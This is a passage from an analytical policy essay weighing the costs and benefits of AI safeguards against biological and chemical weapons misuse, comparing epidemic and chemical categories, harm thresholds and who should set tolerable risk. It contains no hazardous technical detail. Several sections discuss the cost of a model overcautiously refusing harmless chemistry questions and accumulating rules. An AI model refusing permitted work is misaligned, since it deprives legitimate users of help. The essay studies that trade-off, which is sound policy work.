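The reviewers' estimates would also reduce the safeguard's net benefit, to about $8 billion. The median specialist's estimate of expected deaths rose by 2,000 a year, a loss valued at about $17 billion.

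The $100 billion also assumes a model that has passed Righetti's two hypothetical tests. A weaker model would add less harm. Righetti estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year today and attributes roughly a quarter of them, or about 500, to attacks by people without a biology doctorate. Hong and colleagues estimated from their laboratory trial that AI made novices 1.32 times as likely to complete the core sequence. If AI raised the success rate of people without a doctorate by that much and changed nothing else, it would add about 160 deaths a year, a loss valued at $1.3 billion. Preventing half of those deaths would be worth about $670 million, only a little more than the cost of the safeguards.

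Even that is uncertain because the trial's interval is wide. At the lower end, AI makes novices less likely to succeed, so the safeguard has costs but no benefit. At the upper end, the safeguard's benefits exceed its costs by more than $2 billion. This version of the calculation also leaves out any help AI gives to experts and anything newer models can do that mid-2025 models could not.

The added harm also depends on how a developer releases its model. Anterola and colleagues multiply expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a service open to the public, lower for one limited to vetted users, and potentially higher for an open-weight model. If vetting cut this factor to 0.01, an invented value, the $100 billion would fall to $1 billion, and a $500 million safeguard on top of the vetting would only break even. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence for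 these factors, even in cybersecurity, where they have the most data.

### Why each category needs its own calculation

Suppose a developer proposes the epidemic and chemical safeguards as a single package. The package costs $1 billion a year and prevents about $50.04 billion of harm, so it looks like an excellent investment. But the developer would save $458 million a year by dropping the chemical part. This would be easy to miss in the total, because the loss is less than 1% of the gain from preventing epidemics.

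Anterola and colleagues calculate the total risk from AI by subtracting the harm expected without AI from each route's expected harm, then adding up the differences. This is the right way to estimate the total, but someone choosing safeguards should also keep the separate figures, because the total doesn't show which safeguards are worth adopting.

The same mistake is possible within biology. Suppose a narrow classifier prevents half of the epidemic harm for $500 million, and extending it to nearly all biology questions prevents one more percentage point for another $3 billion. The extension costs $3 billion and prevents only $1 billion of harm, but the broad classifier still looks worthwhile as a whole because it prevents $51 billion of harm for $3.5 billion. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Fable 5.

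Adding a category can also greatly increase the benefit. Righetti considered a second scenario in which AI or another technology also helps people discover new viruses with pandemic potential. Expected deaths then rose by 50,000 a year over today's level, a harm worth about $440 billion, compared with 12,000 deaths and $100 billion in the first scenario. For a model with that ability, restrictions on novel agents could prevent up to another $340 billion of harm a year. They could be worthwhile even if they held back a great deal of research, as Anthropic has warned they might.

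An analyst can also make the opposite mistake and assign too much cost to a category. A developer that already runs a classifier for biology has paid for most of the engineering and computing, so the extra cost of covering chemistry comes mainly from blocking harmless chemistry questions. If a rule limited to the most dangerous requests cost only $20 million a year, it would pass the cost-benefit test even if only one extra attack per decade were expected without it.

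### A 50-death line and a $100 billion line

Some researchers also use the legal threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, the computer scientist Stephen Casper, who co-wrote a study of possible AI-enabled terrorism, says his group took its definition of a major incident from such laws. That definition is reasonable for studying how to prepare for an attack, but it would have much larger effects as a rule for restricting models.

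Suppose a developer restricts every category in which one incident could kill more than 50 people. It would have to cover chemical agents and non-transmissible pathogens as well as transmissible ones. If restricting each of the first two categories costs $500 million a year, and each has $83 million of added harm, as in the chemical example, the two restrictions cost $1 billion to prevent $166 million of harm.

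A developer might instead count a weapon as catastrophic only if one incident could cause $100 billion of damage, which equals about 12,000 deaths at the same value per death. That developer would certainly restrict help with transmissible pathogens. It might also restrict help with anthrax, depending on how seriously it took the scenario studies. Its models would still help with most chemistry and refuse plainly dangerous requests as usual.

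Yet the higher line can also give the wrong answer. If AI caused one extra chemical attack every five years, each killing 3,000 people, a single attack would cost about $25 billion, well below the line. The average harm would be $5 billion a year, so a safeguard that halved it would prevent $2.5 billion in harm a year, five times its $500 million cost. The 50-death line can instead include attacks that add little to average harm. An attack that killed 60 people once a century would pass it, although the average cost would be only $5 million a year.

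These errors occur because both thresholds measure the size of an incident and ignore how often it happens. Karnofsky's lower threshold reduces the problem, because the attack that killed 3,000 people would meet it if the attack were likely enough.

Karnofsky and Righetti both use a figure of $100 billion, but Karnofsky's is the damage from one catastrophe, while Righetti's is an average per year. A single epidemic in Righetti's model would cost about $23 trillion, including $1.4 trillion in lost economic output. Righetti compares his yearly average with OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but that definition doesn't specify whether the damage is from one event or an average over many years.

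### The case for concentrating on pandemics

Righetti's main argument for this focus is the size of past epidemics, which have killed about 300,000 people on average. Raising the yearly chance of an epidemic that size by half a percentage point would add 1,500 expected deaths a year, valued at over $12 billion at the rate used above. The same increase in the chance of an attack that kills 100 people would add half an expected death a year.

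He also points out that someone who wants to kill a hundred people can use other weapons, such as conventional explosives, while killing 300,000 plausibly requires a weapon of mass destruction. A model that refuses to help with a chemical weapon may therefore only change which weapon the attacker uses. If 80% of the people it refused switched to something equally deadly, the safeguard in the chemical example would prevent about $8 million of harm a year instead of $42 million. An attacker who wanted to start a pandemic would have no such substitute.

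A narrow focus also avoids most of the cost to people who work with chemicals. If every additional restriction makes the model less useful, it makes sense to start with the restrictions that prevent the most harm relative to the value of the research lost.

### The case for covering more

Hersman and Nelson argue the opposite in their February 2026 article for Time, which RAND also lists as a commentary. They think that companies and their advisers are too concerned with the "lone wolf virus terrorist", and that states and organised groups get far too little attention as a result. They don't object to work on pandemics.

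Some critics want separate tests for viruses and chemistry because tests about viruses are a poor guide to chemistry. They complain that some companies publish results for pandemics without reporting whether the same models could help with chemical or improvised explosive attacks.

They also worry that a system that can "only flash red for the apocalypse" would miss early signs, such as a chemical plot that serves as practice for a biological one. They argue that AI could help people avoid export controls. If they are right, a developer should not assume that supplier checks will work as well as they do now.

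Ryan Brobst, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, takes the argument about probability further in Breaking Defense's *Overlooking the obvious* (2026). He thinks AI companies should take conventional weapons about as seriously as weapons of mass destruction, because terrorists already kill thousands of people a year with guns and explosives. The Boston Marathon bombing killed five people by his count, and the Oklahoma City bombing killed 168. He attributes much of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could improve.

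### How both arguments fare against the numbers

Righetti's figures support giving pandemics priority if a model can help a novice as much as his scenario assumes. In that case, the added harm from epidemics is 1,200 times that of the chemical example. With the smaller uplift estimated from the laboratory trial, it is only about 16 times as large, and two extra chemical attacks a year that killed 100 people each would cause more added harm than epidemics. That rate of attacks is far above any in the historical record, but the gap between the categories is now small enough that an analyst can't ignore errors in the estimates.

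The demand for separate tests is Hersman and Nelson's strongest point, and it doesn't depend on chemical attacks being common. Suppose there is a 95% chance that AI adds $83 million a year of chemical harm and a 5% chance that it adds $5 billion. The average is about $330 million a year, so a safeguard that costs $500 million a year and prevents half the harm isn't worthwhile. If a test could reveal which figure is correct, the developer would restrict the model only in the dangerous case, where the safeguard would save $2 billion a year more than it costs. A 5% chance of that gain is worth $100 million a year, which should easily pay for a good test. A less accurate test would be worth less, but the example shows why a developer may have good reason to test for chemical uplift before it has good reason to restrict chemistry.

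Their argument that smaller attacks are more probable is a weaker case for expensive restrictions. A safeguard that costs $500 million breaks even only if there are 1.2 additional 100-death attacks every year. One additional attack every two years would be terrible, but it is less than half the required rate. The higher probability matters much more for a $20 million safeguard, which breaks even with one additional attack about every 20 years.

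Neglecting groups and states is more serious because they could kill more people per attack. The $500 million safeguard would break even if AI raised the annual probability of an attack with 10,000 deaths by 1.2 percentage points. However, a state programme has its own experts and can run an open-weight model, so restricting a commercial model might prevent 5% of the harm instead of half. The safeguard would then need an increase of 12 percentage points to break even. These actors are worth studying, but blocking ordinary users' questions may be a poor way to stop them.

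Even a small benefit from catching early signs could change the result. If monitoring for chemical misuse raised the share of epidemic harm prevented from 50% to 50.5%, it would prevent an additional $500 million in harm a year, enough to cover the full cost of the chemical safeguard. But no published study shows how many people move from chemical to biological plans, and the effect could even be negative if false alarms about chemistry distracted the staff who look for biological threats. A developer can also watch for suspicious patterns without blocking chemistry questions, which would provide most of the warning while disrupting chemists' work much less.

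Breaking Defense's focus on probability implies that anyone who wants to cover chemical weapons because such attacks are more likely than pandemics should care even more about guns and bombs. If conventional attacks kill 5,000 people a year and AI makes them 10% deadlier (both invented figures), AI adds 500 deaths a year, or about $4.2 billion in annual harm. That is 50 times the harm in the chemical example. But the stronger safeguards Brobst wants on translating technical manuals could hinder a lot of legitimate work by soldiers, historians and journalists.

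### Inputs that nobody can check

The most basic objection to all these calculations is that they look more scientific than they are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges substantial uncertainty about how much AI raises biological and chemical risk overall. Righetti notes that Matthew Bunn and John Mueller used similar models of nuclear terrorism but reached vastly different conclusions. He also mentions a 2005 survey in which experts saw a 50% chance of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack within five years, an estimate that could not have been proved wrong whether or not an attack occurred.

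A break-even calculation is less vulnerable to this objection because it doesn't require a precise estimate. An analyst who can't tell whether AI adds $10 billion or $1 trillion a year of epidemic harm can still be fairly confident that it adds more than $1 billion, at least for a model as capable as the one in Righetti's scenario. When the plausible range includes the break-even point, as it does for uplift of the size measured in the laboratory trial, the calculation can't settle the decision and is mainly useful for showing which measurement would help most.

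### How much weight extreme outcomes deserve

Some people object that an average gives too little weight to the worst outcomes. A million deaths in one pandemic may do more damage than a million deaths spread over many years, because hospitals, food supplies and governments could fail at the same time. An analyst can allow for this by raising the number of deaths to a power slightly above one. This strengthens the case for concentrating on pandemics. With a power of 1.2, an attack that kills 100 people counts about 2.5 times as much as before, and an epidemic that kills 2.5 million counts 19 times as much.

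Others think extreme outcomes already have too much influence. The sources Righetti reviewed mostly put the average death toll of an epidemic at 1 million to 4.5 million, but this falls to 0.4 million to 1.1 million when he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people. So well over half of the expected harm may come from epidemics deadlier than any on record, except perhaps a few historical plagues. If a tiny chance of an even larger disaster can always outweigh everything else, whoever imagines the worst disaster has an advantage in the debate.

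Publishing the result with and without the most extreme outcomes would let readers see how much the result depends on them. In this case the decision would stay the same, since even a quarter of the $100 billion would give the epidemic safeguard a net benefit of $12 billion.

### Fairness to the victims of smaller attacks

The calculation gives each of the 100 deaths from chemical weapons the same value as a death in a pandemic. The safeguard fails the cost-benefit test because it would save five people a year at a cost of $100 million each. At $8.3 million per life, the same money could save 60 people elsewhere, and they have an equal claim to protection.

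The moral view that a state has a special duty to protect people from deliberate attack is reasonable, but it would justify this particular safeguard only if a death in an attack counted for 12 times as much as other deaths. Injuries are a better reason to change the result. The Tokyo attack injured more than 400 people for every person it killed. If each 100-death attack also injured 5,000 people, at an average loss of $200,000 per person, the number of extra attacks needed to break even would fall from 1.2 to about 0.55 a year.

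The dollar value assigned to each death matters less here. Righetti uses an American figure but considers lower values defensible for the world as a whole, including one of $3 million that treats everyone's years of life equally. That figure would reduce the benefit in both categories by the same proportion, so the epidemic safeguard would still easily pass the cost-benefit test and the chemical one would fail it by more.

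### Refusals that need little justification

A developer doesn't need a careful estimate of harm before teaching its model to refuse a direct request for a nerve agent. Karnofsky reserves if-then commitments for risks that are difficult or expensive to reduce. If a quick and cheap measure is enough, developers can take it as soon as the risk seems even somewhat plausible. He adds that cheaper measures require less proof of the harm's likelihood or size.

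This makes the choice of categories less stark. In the chemical example, any safeguard that prevents half of the harm is worthwhile if it costs less than $42 million a year. A developer could therefore leave chemical weapons out of the threshold that triggers expensive protections and still refuse obvious weapons requests, monitor accounts and ban people who appear to be planning an attack.

But the costs of cheap measures can add up. Fifty separate rules that each cost $20 million a year in lost work would cost $1 billion a year in total, even though each rule would look reasonable on its own. Casper argues in the Harvard Gazette that a developer can't minimise risk and maximise legitimate usefulness at the same time. It is therefore worth occasionally checking how many harmless questions even simple refusals block.

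Righetti also favours limited measures. He writes that the risk in his scenarios, tens of thousands of expected deaths a year, "demands action, but not overreaction", because natural pandemics and other threats to health also need attention. He compares targeted safeguards to compulsory seat belts, which made driving safer without a ban on cars.

### Who should decide what risk is acceptable

A safeguard can be worth its cost and still leave too much risk. In the epidemic example, halving the harm leaves $50 billion a year in expected damage. Whether to release the model at all is a separate decision. It depends on whether the model's benefits exceed the remaining harm and whether the public would accept that risk in exchange for them.

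According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), established risk management standards in other industries usually base decisions on an explicit level of tolerable risk, whereas AI developers mostly rely on capability thresholds. Raman and colleagues observe that a capability threshold still contains an unstated judgement about tolerable risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that companies publish the maximum risk they will accept in each area, ideally as a probability and a severity. A company might accept no more than a 0.01 percentage point increase in the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills over 10,000 people. In Righetti's scenario, AI raises that chance by about 0.9 percentage points, so safeguards would have to prevent nearly 99% of the increase to meet this limit. The $500 million safeguard that prevented half of the increase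 would leave about 0.45 percentage points, far above the limit, even though it would pass the cost-benefit test.

Companies are badly placed to choose that maximum alone, because most of the people who might die in an epidemic are not their customers and have no say in their decisions. A company that sets a strict limit may also lose business to one that doesn't. Anterola and colleagues therefore propose common minimum thresholds with independent audits, and would let any company be stricter. Karnofsky thinks the public should have a say, since deciding which catastrophes justify expensive precautions depends partly on values.

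Governments have more authority to make this choice, but officials lack companies' data on suspicious users and a full understanding of what the models can do, as Hersman and Nelson point out. Companies, in turn, lack classified intelligence about who might attack. Hersman and Nelson propose partnerships in which staff with security clearance could combine this information. These staff could estimate the likelihood of chemical attacks and of attacks by states much better than anyone working from public sources, but the public would have to trust estimates it couldn't check.
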